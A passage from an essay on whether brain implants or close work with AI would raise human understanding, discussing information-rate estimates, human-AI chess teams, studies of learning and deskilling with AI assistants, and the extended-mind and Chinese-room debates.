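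The results are still uneven. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall of stimulus features and categories*, patients saw images, received stimulation meant for a particular kind of content, and later had to recognise the images among others. The team analysed each combination of patient and image category separately. Memory performance changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations, improving in about 15 percent and worsening in about 7 percent. The review *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls memory implants "still largely exploratory" because scientists do not fully understand how human memory works.

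These trials tested patients' memory for words and images. They did not test reasoning, so they provide no evidence that an implant has improved anyone's reasoning. The word lists also did not test the kind of memory that would help most with a 15,000-page proof. Recalling nouns after a delay shows how much a person has stored, but a mathematician needs to hold more of the proof in mind at once to connect its distant parts.

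### Ten bits per second

Elon Musk gives a different reason for wanting an implant. He thinks people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow to keep up with thought. Zheng and Meister argue that thought is about as slow as the fingers.

They estimate the speed of behaviour by asking how many different things a person could have done in a given time, and counting only differences that matter to the task. Suppose a fast typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. Her keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information on average. After a "q", for instance, the "u" tells a reader almost nothing. Her rate is therefore

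2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

How hard she hits the keys does not count, because it makes no difference to the text.

To test whether her fingers hold her back, Zheng and Meister looked at competitors who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards came to about 18 bits per second, and strings of ones and zeros to about 5.

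The senses take in information far faster than behaviour uses it. Each of the roughly six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Behaviour uses roughly one bit for every hundred million that arrive.

The same rate limits what a person can learn in a lifetime. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire

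10 bits/s × 3.15 × 10⁹ s = 3.15 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 4 gigabytes.

Zheng and Meister list higher rates for some tasks, including up to 45 bits per second for reading English. At that speed the total would be about 18 gigabytes, which still fits on a cheap memory stick. They estimate that the brain's synapses could hold at most about 50,000 gigabytes. That figure is surely too generous, but it suggests that few people need an implant with extra storage. People have much more trouble taking in information and recalling it than storing it.

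Zheng and Meister think inner life feels richer than speech because a person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second and feels as if she could do them all together, although she does them one after another. They call this the "Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

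### What the estimate leaves out

Human speech carries about 39 bits per second if researchers count the sounds and about 13 if they count the words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). That threefold difference is tiny compared with the millionfold increase in thinking speed that some people hope for.

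A larger omission is everything the brain does without conscious thought. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. But he had also called the original argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which are what matter for understanding a proof.

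Matt Angle's company, Paradromics, makes implants that record at high rates, so he has a commercial reason to defend them. He makes two replies in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The first, about engineering, is that an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to find the few bits that express a decision. Similarly, a traffic camera needs a sharp picture to read a licence plate, although the number itself takes only a few dozen bits to send. He is right, and Jiang agrees that extra electrodes can make decoding more accurate even when the final message is short.

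Angle's other reply is about experience. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe the scene to a blind person in words, and that a paralysed person could direct a robotic exoskeleton by voice. Angle answers that people who have lost their sight want to see again, and paralysed people want to control their own bodies. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each decision conveys one bit of information. Watching the screen, aiming and feeling the ball leave the hands involve far more information and provide most of the enjoyment.

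This is a good argument for giving patients high-rate implants. It doesn't show that such an implant would help a healthy person think better, and Angle doesn't say it would. He largely accepts that decisions are slow, and jokes that, if so, "our thinking" may be the part of us that most needs replacing.

Kurzweil does propose something like that, since he wants the cloud to take part in thinking, whereas Musk mostly complains about how slowly thoughts get out. The estimate of 10 bits per second is weaker evidence against Kurzweil because it describes the brain's output, not the traffic inside. By Zheng and Meister's own figures, a single neuron in the cortex transmits about as much information as a whole person's behaviour. An artificial layer could in principle exchange far more information with the neocortex than a person could type.

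Bits per second also don't measure understanding. A typist copying a proof she can't follow produces the same 10 bits per second as a mathematician who knows why every step is there. Jiang makes the related point that in conversation, a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that both speakers already share. If an implant gave Molly a richer grasp of each idea, she could understand much more without her bit rate increasing.

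It is unclear whether extra layers would do this. People seem to think slowly because they follow one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Nobody knows why, but Zheng and Meister doubt that the cause is a shortage of neurons. A realistic simulation of simple decision-making needs only about 2,000, and the prefrontal cortex alone has enough for the brains of 5,000 fruit flies. They suggest that early nervous systems evolved to steer an animal towards food, and an animal can follow only one path at once. If the limit comes from how the brain is organised, adding neurons in the cloud may not remove it.

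It may also be hard to speed up the thinking that people already do. Brain rhythms run at similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ thousands of times in size. Jiang reports a suggestion that this is because the brain has to keep time with muscles, which work at similar speeds across mammals. He leaves open the possibility that people have a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches their behaviour, because nobody has yet measured whether they do. He expects better implants to bring substantial gains at first and smaller ones later, as the time people need to form and confirm their thoughts becomes the bottleneck.

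### Bostrom's objections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that implants are a good route to superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In his book *Superintelligence*, he argues that the surgery is risky, that eyes and screens already supply more information than people can use, and that each brain encodes meaning in its own way.

The surgical risk matters much more for enhancement than for therapy. A paralysed person may accept a brain operation to be able to talk to her family, but a healthy person would have to accept it for something like an extra word on every second list. A healthy user would also depend on the manufacturer for as long as the device stayed in her head. Zheng and Meister point out that the main companies behind one kind of retinal implant have gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.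 If Merge Labs or Subsense finds a way to avoid surgery, this objection will be much weaker, though the other two will remain.

The point about eyes and screens is a strong argument against any implant meant to deliver information. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. That is a hundred times the rate Vinge hoped to get by plugging into the nerve, and people with healthy eyes already have the connection. Patients can benefit from a much slower link than the 100 bits per second he had in mind for them. At one bit per character, the implant that decodes 62 words a minute delivers only about 5 bits per second.

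Bostrom's remaining objection is the most serious one for Kurzweil, because it applies to a connection of any speed.

### Each brain has its own code

Two computers can exchange a document because they use the same file format, but brains have no shared format. Molly's idea of a telephone depends on connections between her neurons that grew out of her own experience, and another person's idea depends on different connections. Copying activity from one brain into another might therefore produce nonsense. People get around this by using language. The speaker translates private thoughts into words and the listener translates the words back into thoughts, which is slow but works between any two people who share a language.

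The trials give some idea of how much the code differs from person to person. Brosler and colleagues found that areas for the hands, the head and the mouth lay in roughly the same order in all three of their participants. The details differed, and the areas were much more mixed together in the participant with ALS. Even one person's code depends on what else she is doing. Software trained on phrases attempted alone was worse at recognising the same phrases during a gesture than software trained on phrases and gestures attempted together.

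An experiment with rats suggests that not every neural code is completely private. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers recorded patterns from the hippocampus of some rats and used them to stimulate others, whose working memory then improved. But helping a rat hold on to information during a delay falls far short of giving it an idea it has never had.

Physical skills raise a further difficulty. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, hearing, past experience and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might help someone learn a skill faster, but she would still need to practise. Jiang does not extend this argument to facts and abstract ideas, which depend less on a person's body.

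One possible solution is to let the brain learn the machine's code by growing up with it, as in Vinge's proposed experiments on animal embryos. He expected no success in the first years but hoped the experiments might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

A child with such a link might learn to use it as naturally as she learns to see, but this might only give her a new sense, without letting her follow two lines of thought at once. Sighted children already grow up with a connection from the eyes to the brain that carries millions of bits per second, and they still end up typing at 10 bits per second. Her parents would also have to agree to brain surgery on a healthy baby for uncertain benefits, and the implant would be three decades out of date by the time she was thirty.

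AI might instead learn the brain's code. This already works for reading simple intentions, because researchers can tell a participant which phrase to attempt and train the software on her brain activity as she tries. After enough examples, the software can recognise the phrase from her brain activity alone. Better AI should need fewer examples and handle larger vocabularies.

Writing ideas into the brain is harder because the examples are harder to get. The software could stimulate one site at a time while Molly reported what she noticed. With a million sites and five seconds for each, this would take 58 days without a break, and most ideas probably depend on combinations of sites. An AI could save time by recording how her brain responded, so that she didn't have to describe it. It could also record her brain activity while she read or listened, and learn which patterns went with which ideas.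 With enough data, it might be able to bring to her mind any idea she already had.

But Kurzweil promises thoughts that no present brain can hold. The AI could not find Molly's code for an idea she had never had by recording her brain, because her brain would not yet have one. It would have to build the new idea out of ideas she already had and check at each stage that she was following, as a good teacher does without an implant.

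## Does working with AI make people smarter today?

People already use AI every day through screens and keyboards, so we can find out how it affects their thinking without implants. Some supporters of merging with machines see this everyday use as the start of the merger. In the critical article *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Émile Torres (2026) reports that Sam Altman argued in 2017 that merging was people's best chance of surviving superintelligence. Altman has also suggested that the merger might start with people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Kurzweil recently expressed a similar idea when he said that people are expanding how they think, giving language inside a machine as his example. If they are right, the effects on people's thinking should be measurable now.

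The benefit of working with AI can be measured in three ways. A student may do better with an AI assistant than she did without it. She and the assistant may also do better together than the assistant would alone, which means that she is contributing something. And she may do better without the assistant than she did before using it, which means that she herself has changed. Someone who merely relays a chess computer's moves does well only by the first measure. Kurzweil's claim is about understanding, so the third measure matters most to it.

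### Teams at the chessboard

Chess programs could already beat almost everyone in 1993, when Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers into tournaments. He wanted to know whether a person could use the programs' power "to get something even better". Garry Kasparov later promoted the same idea, and in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) he described the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

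The best-known trial was an online "freestyle" tournament in June 2005, in which players could use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers and four chess programs. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong human partner, who also had computers, by 2.5 points to 1.5. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. Under the Elo system, which converts rating differences into expected scores, a player that far behind should score

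1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003 points per game,

or about one point in 317 games, if neither side has a computer.

According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, neither the 16-processor nor the 32-processor version of Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, reached the finals. Only the larger one, which had some human help, had any chance of qualifying. Teams were beating the best machines, as Vinge had hoped.

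*Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov crediting the amateurs with skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concludes that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He also says that the grandmasters understood chess better. They lost, which makes the tournament awkward evidence for anyone who hopes that tools will increase understanding. It was also a single event, and its four-game final was decided by one point.

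The human share of the work then shrank. The clearest record comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about a move and the rules allow computers. Edwards (2023) described the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, shortly after winning the 32nd world championship. A few years earlier, he could still win by out-researching his opponents. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left him a pawn ahead in an endgame that his opponent could draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

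Neural network engines ended most of this within about two years. When Edwards ran them on his old games, they found serious errors in almost all of them. He had won his title with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. In another game of his final, Edwards had a plan that was too long for the computers to calculate. He had to give it up because it needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw.

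The next final lasted almost three years, and ten people shared the title. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) writes that 126 games ended in draws and that the only ten wins came from the sudden death of one of the players.

The players may have contributed something despite so many draws, though too little to decide a world championship. If perfect play leads to a draw, no team can beat another that plays perfectly, however much its human member helps. A commenter in the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* argues that people still help, for example by finding mistakes in opening books and steering opponents into them, but admits that this takes a lot of time.

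Young chess players have probably learned a great deal from computers, even though they cannot consult them during a game. Kasparov writes that strong software gave children a top-level opponent at home, so countries with few coaches could now produce prodigies. He was coaching one at the time, Magnus Carlsen of Norway. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. By 2010 players had broken it twenty more times, the youngest at twelve. Other changes in the game may explain part of this trend.

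### Person, machine or both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers more than chess. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper measures the differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

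People with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it. But people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23).

When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

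Two tasks from one of the experiments suggest why. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

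There was something to gain on both tasks. If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right

1 − (0.27 × 0.19) ≈ 95 percent of the time on birds, and

1 − (0.27 × 0.45) ≈ 88 percent of the time on reviews.

The people looking at birds got most of the possible gain, while those reading reviews got none of it.

Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference. This weakens the hope that machines will keep people up to date by explaining things to them, although an AI that people can question may do better than the systems in these experiments. Pairs did somewhat better on open-ended tasks such as writing, where they slightly outperformed either partner alone (0.19), but that gain could be due to chance.

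AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023. If the pattern still holds, a person who has the final say over a better machine will make the decision worse more often than before. The correspondence players avoided this, perhaps because they were experts with plenty of time, but they had little left to add.

Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that AI cannot do alone. Colonoscopy is one, because a doctor steers the camera while software marks possible polyps on the screen. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which the software raised detection among doctors of every skill level. The size and value of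 such gains are less certain. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers 17,604 colonoscopies, found a detection rate of 29.5 percent with AI and 27.3 percent without it. Most of the extra finds were tiny, and doctors with AI found no more of the advanced adenomas.

### Pupils and programmers without their assistants

A person may do better with AI and still learn less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this on nearly 1,000 mathematics pupils in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four ninety-minute sessions. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints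 but not the answer, and a control group had no AI.

The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, and the tutor version raised them by 127 percent. All the pupils then took a test without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group. The tutor's design had prevented the harm, but its users had learned nothing extra despite their much higher practice scores. Knowledge at Wharton adds that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, so people who feel that AI is making them smarter may be mistaken. The trial covered only one school and a few lessons, and today's models are much better than GPT-4.

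*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three more recent randomised experiments, which used GPT-5 and involved 1,222 people. Two tested fractions and one tested reading comprehension. In the first, one group solved twelve fraction problems with an assistant that already had the answers, then lost access to it without warning. Everyone was then given three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent in the control group, and skipped more of them.

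That comparison was flawed. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed weak solvers from the control group but kept weak solvers whose AI assistant had given them the answers. In the second experiment, the team based exclusions on a test everyone took before the practice. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

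The result also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. Nobody was paid more for correct answers, which may have made it easier to give up.

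Professionals learning on the job had similar trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

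Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens to see how they had used the assistant. Four people who left all the coding to it finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Four who kept asking it to find their mistakes took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent. These groups are tiny, and the people who asked better questions may already have been better programmers.

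Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. People who work without AI are also getting harder to find. In two pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway.

### Doctors who lose the software

Most people in these experiments were learning or practising something. Experts might lose their skills if software does part of the work. The most widely reported evidence for this comes from colonoscopy.

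Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In the three months before AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

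The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The centres with the highest initial detection rates saw the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been partly luck. Even when they used AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance. If it was real, either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the patients or the workload had changed.

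Later work has not confirmed the loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software. It was 36.3 percent after the software was removed, which was no better than at the start once the team adjusted for differences such as the patients' ages. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. The team had expected the improvement to last, but found no lasting gain or loss of skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

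One study did find that some doctors learned while working with AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a single centre, where half the rooms had the detection software. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved even when they worked without AI. Those who started below that rate neither improved nor got worse. The research team included developers of the software, so an independent replication would be useful.

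Spotting a polyp depends more on a trained eye than on understanding why something is so. But these studies show that skills built over years of practice don't necessarily disappear when a machine starts to help.

### Who does the thinking

In the learning experiments, people tended to do worst when they left the thinking to the machine. Many just asked it for answers, but attempting the problem first was not enough to prevent poor results. The programmers with the lowest scores relied on the assistant to find and fix the mistakes in their code instead of using it to understand them. A child who plays against a chess program has to choose her own moves and work out why the bad ones failed. A good endoscopist is already searching the screen when the software marks a polyp she has missed. Both make their own judgement, get a quick correction and know enough to learn from it. This would explain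 why the weaker endoscopists in Okumura's study learned nothing from the marks that helped their colleagues.

My best guess is that a tool improves people's understanding when they make their own attempt and use the tool to work out what was wrong with it. If they leave either step to the tool, they produce more without understanding more. There is still little evidence that such tools can teach people more than ordinary practice does. The chess prodigies and the improving endoscopists were not in randomised trials, and the hints that Bastani's team tested worked only as well as practice without AI.

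If this is right, a faster connection could make learning worse. Some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study spent several minutes writing a single question, rereading the instructions and rewording it. Shen and Tamkin think this time may have helped the programmers learn, and they expect people to learn even less from assistants that don't need to be asked. Kurzweil sees the slowness of external devices as a barrier to remove. But if a cloud neocortex gave Molly the answer before she had finished forming the question, she would miss the part of the work that seems to teach people most.

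Kurzweil could reply that nobody is going to switch the machine off. If the machine really is part of a merged person's mind, testing her without it would be as unfair as testing someone with part of her brain missing. This is a reasonable objection to relying on unaided tests, but a good result with the machine on doesn't show that the person understands more. The ten correspondence champions used their engines throughout, and their results don't show which of them understood chess best.

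## Would the added intelligence be the person's own?

Switching off a merged person's machine to test her understanding is unfair only if the machine is part of her mind. If it is a separate mind that sends her messages, the test shows what she herself understands.

Suppose Molly has an implant that gives her the correct answer to any hard question she thinks of. She imagines a chessboard with two opposite corners missing and wonders whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, could cover the remaining 62 squares. The answer "no" comes to her at once. Someone without the implant could try arrangements for hours and still not be sure. But the reason is short. Every domino covers one square of each colour, and opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

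A person who grasps this reason can use it in new cases. If the missing corners are on the same side of the board, they have different colours, so equal numbers of each colour remain, and 31 dominoes do fit. Molly would get that case right too, but by asking the implant again, so her correct answers don't tell us whether she understands.

### Otto's notebook

The extended mind is the thesis that tools outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin their case for it with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Choosing and pressing a button to turn a shape takes about 300 milliseconds, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so the button does a job the imagination would otherwise do. Clark and Chalmers then imagine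 a player whose neural implant turns shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as part of her thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button's work just because it happens outside her head. Under their parity principle, a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it.

In their main example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

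Four features of the case support this conclusion. Otto regularly consults the notebook, can easily find the information in it, trusts that information automatically, and consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

Clark and Chalmers do not require a fast connection for something to count as part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga's friend Lucy has a biological memory with only a poor link to the rest of her brain, but she still believes what she can recall without much trouble. If they are right, Otto has already merged with his notebook, and Kurzweil is wrong to treat the slowness of external devices as the main barrier to merging.

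Molly's implant has the first three features but lacks the fourth, because she had never considered the domino problem before she asked about it. A plausible view is that the implant's work is part of her thinking, but that she believes an answer only once she has received it. If the fourth feature didn't matter, she would already believe every answer the implant could give her, including answers to questions she will never think of, and that is hard to accept.

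Otto's notebook is also a poor guide to understanding, because there is nothing to understand about an address. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that Molly believes, and perhaps knows, that the dominoes won't fit, not that she understands why. Trusting the implant automatically may even make her less likely to understand. If she looked for the reason behind every answer, the implant would be more like an adviser than a memory, but she would be more likely to find out why the answers were right.

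Generative AI fits the notebook model less well than an implant that stores facts, because a chatbot composes something new, while Otto's notebook gives him back what he wrote down. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, therefore place this kind of joint work between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into a tool. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) warn that such AI may reduce students' cognitive activity by substituting for it. The worry is sensible but hard to reconcile with the parity principle. If the chatbot's work counts as the student's thinking, her thinking has moved to the chatbot without decreasing, so the warning makes sense only if it matters what her own brain does.

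### The mathematician's pencil

The main objection comes from Adams and Aizawa, who accuse Clark in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* of confusing being connected to a mind with being part of it. They joke that the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are connected to the muscle but aren't part of it.

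They think a process must have the right nature to count as thinking, and propose that it must involve states whose meaning does not depend on convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean something because English speakers use them in a certain way, but Otto's brain can represent a tree without any such convention.

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark (2006) replies that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, yet it is part of a monkey that does. A part need not have every property of the whole. He also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, to be read later. The text on those pages has its meaning by convention, but he thinks we would readily count the store as part of a Martian's memory.

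Clark is right that a pencil or an implant doesn't have to think by itself to be part of something that thinks, but he still has to show that easy access and trust are enough to make it a part. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains and tools process information on different principles. They pointed out that DVD players, digital cameras and personal computers could not process language or recognise faces in varied conditions, as brains can. AI now does both, so these abilities alone no longer show a difference in principles, though AI may still work very differently from a brain.

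Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, reject the charge that Clark's argument is a fallacy, but they hold that thinking spreads across a person and a tool only if the whole system takes responsibility for how it handles meaning. We could apply this condition to Molly by imagining a fault that makes the implant answer "no" when the missing corners are on the same side. She will notice the mistake if she has grasped the point about colours, but accept it if she only receives answers. However, the implant might also detect and correct the error before Molly learned of it. The whole system would then have taken responsibility, even though she still wouldn't know why any of the answers were right.

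### Facts without reasons

The philosopher Michael Lynch writes more directly about understanding. Lynch (2014), in *Neuromedia, extended knowledge and understanding*, asks readers to imagine the functions of a smartphone shrunk to the size of a cell and connected to their brains. People with this "neuromedia" could look things up online as easily as they now remember them. He returned to the idea in his book *The Internet of Us*. In an interview about the book, Abbany's *How the 'internet of us' is failing us* (2016), Lynch says that our devices are good at supplying separate facts but that lists of facts leave out the hows and whys. A historian, for example, knows not only when events happened but also how and why.

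Molly is in this position with the dominoes. She could use the implant to look up the reason, since the internet contains explanations as well as facts, and find that every domino covers one square of each colour. But she could remember this as another fact without connecting it to the missing corners. To understand the answer, she has to make that connection herself, as she would if she had read it in a book.

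Lynch asks whether knowing is something people do or something they can outsource to instruments. Outsourcing works well for remembering an address, but it is much harder to see how Molly could outsource understanding how two facts fit together and still be the one who understands it.

His argument doesn't apply to an implant that changes how she reasons. Suppose it gives her no answers but enlarges her working memory, so she can picture all 62 squares at once and track their colours as she lays the dominoes. She might then notice the imbalance herself, and her understanding would be as much her own as if she had used pencil and paper.

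In an earlier draft of *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers imagine people plugging modules into their brains, one for extra short-term memory and another to help with geometric reasoning. They consider both to be part of the person's thinking while she uses them. But the two could affect her understanding very differently. With extra memory, Molly would still have to find the reason herself, while a geometry module might find it and give her only the conclusion.

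### A rulebook in the head

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which characters to send back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he has no idea what any of it means. One objection is that the man is only a component, and that the system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the whole rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he would still understand no Chinese even though the entire system was now inside him.

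An implant's understanding may not become the owner's just because the implant is in her skull. If Searle is right about the rulebook, a program can be inside her head without her understanding anything new. Being inside the head may not be necessary either, since a device outside it can be part of the mind if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto.

Defenders of the system can say that the man has created a second mind in his own head, which understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle's story does not rule this out. But a second mind wouldn't satisfy Molly, who already has George, the machine intelligence, to understand things for her. With a second George inside her skull, she would still understand no more than she does now.

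The man's Chinese has no connection with anything else he knows. He can reply perfectly to a warning about rain in Chinese and then leave home without an umbrella. Molly is slightly better off, because she knows what "no" means and can stop trying to arrange the dominoes. But the reason for the answer is just as isolated from the rest of her mind. If the implant made that reason available to her other thoughts, she could explain it in her own words, use it when tiling a bathroom, and reject a wrong answer.

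Searle could still insist that the implant understands nothing, since it only runs a program. But Molly could learn from it anyway, just as people learn geometry from a textbook that understands nothing.

It also should not matter that the idea came from a machine. Clark and Chalmers point out that much ordinary thinking, such as retrieving memories and processing language, happens outside consciousness. People often have a good idea without knowing how their brains produced it. If the idea of counting the colours simply occurred to Molly, and she saw why it settled the question, she would understand the answer as well as anyone.

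If all Molly received was a strong feeling that the answer was no, she would not. She might mistake that feeling for her own insight until someone asked her to explain it. *Neuromedia, Cognitive Offloading, and Intellectual Perseverance* (Turner, 2022) quotes the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's description of neuromedia so well integrated that its users often can't distinguish it from their own thinking.

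The domino argument is short enough for anyone to keep in mind all at once. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis turns out to have no short version, an implant could bring only pieces of it to Molly's attention while the machine kept track of the rest. She might be able to answer any question about any piece, but whether she understood the whole proof would depend on whether the machine's work was really hers.

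### Would the machine part be conscious?

Clark and Chalmers find it implausible that consciousness extends into Otto's notebook. So the machine could be part of Molly's mind without being part of her experience. If understanding is only an ability to explain things and deal with new cases, that may not matter. But someone who wants to *see* why a theorem is true presumably wants the conscious experience of seeing it.

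Chalmers has a separate argument that silicon could be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace Molly's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, because her muscles keep receiving the same signals. If the finished silicon brain has no experiences, they must have either vanished all at once or faded. It seems arbitrary that one more chip would make them all vanish. If they faded, then halfway through Molly would have only a dim impression of a red tomato while sincerely insisting that it looked as bright as ever. Philosophers call felt qualities such as redness qualia, so this is the "fading qualia" argument. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone whose reasoning works perfectly could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that Molly's experiences would most likely stay the same.

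The argument depends on how implausible that mistake is. Some people who go blind through brain damage insist they can still see, so large errors about one's own experience happen. Chalmers can answer that these patients have damaged brains, whereas every part of Molly's brain is doing its usual job.

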